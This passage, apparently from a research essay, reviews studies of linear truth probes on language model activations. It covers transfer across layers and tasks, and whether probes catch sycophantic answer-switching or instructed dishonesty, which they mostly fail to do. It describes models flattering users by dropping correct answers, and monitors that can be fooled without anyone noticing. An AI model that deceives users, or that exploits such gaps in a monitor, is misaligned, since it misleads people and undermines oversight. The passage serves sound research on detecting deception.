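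Later studies found that transfer depends on the model, the layer and the task. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested models of increasing ability and suggested that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) says that earlier study found strong transfer across simple logical changes but weaker transfer to harder sets of questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reported that probes generally failed on new tasks, although those trained on one test of factual recall worked on others.

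Poulis and colleagues examined every layer of four models. In the 32-layer version of Llama 3.1, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified similar sentences almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But up to layer 10 it classified negated sentences almost exactly backwards, and it started to get them right only in the middle layers. The two directions Bürger and colleagues found, one for truth in general and one that depends on negation, seem to reflect a stage in between. This doesn't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers of an older model. The difference between the models may explain the rest.

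In the same study, probes on the early to middle layers could detect whether simple statements about cities were true, but later layers were needed when the model had to calculate, as in arithmetic or counting the German cities in a list. The probes also generalised less well after a few extra steps of reasoning. Telling the model to judge whether each statement was correct changed the probe's direction and could improve transfer to other simple facts. So a probe that works on plain facts may not work on the consequences of a complicated plan, which is where developers would most want to use it.

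Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes for truth transferred well between definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They also tested the probes on sycophantic lies. They asked a model a science question, then asked it again after adding that the user was an expert who preferred another answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. Given a lie and an honest answer, the probes trained on ordinary truths identified the lie only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

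However, a model that switches its answer may not be lying. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics prefers answer A, that is some evidence for A, and the model's belief may have changed. In that case, the probes would be correct not to detect a lie. Ying and colleagues assume that the model's first answer is its real belief. Checking how the model uses each answer afterwards would help test that assumption.

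They also told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that true statements went against the user's expectations and counted as lies. A probe for plain truth should get these cases backwards, while a probe for honesty should get them right. The existing probes again did little better than chance, which suggests that they weren't cleanly tracking truth or honesty.

When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on every kind of example, it did well on all of them. So the information was in the activations, but training the probe to detect it required labelled examples of the unusual cases. Developers won't have such examples for a new kind of lie. They can't produce any for a belief that nobody can put into words, because this kind of training starts from sentences that people have labelled true or false.

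Even the successful probe may not have found what the model uses to judge what is true. Pushing activations along the directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction slightly worsened its performance. The general direction meets the information condition, but there is little evidence that it meets the use condition. If the model doesn't use that direction, developers who monitor it could get accurate readings for years without measuring what the model believes.
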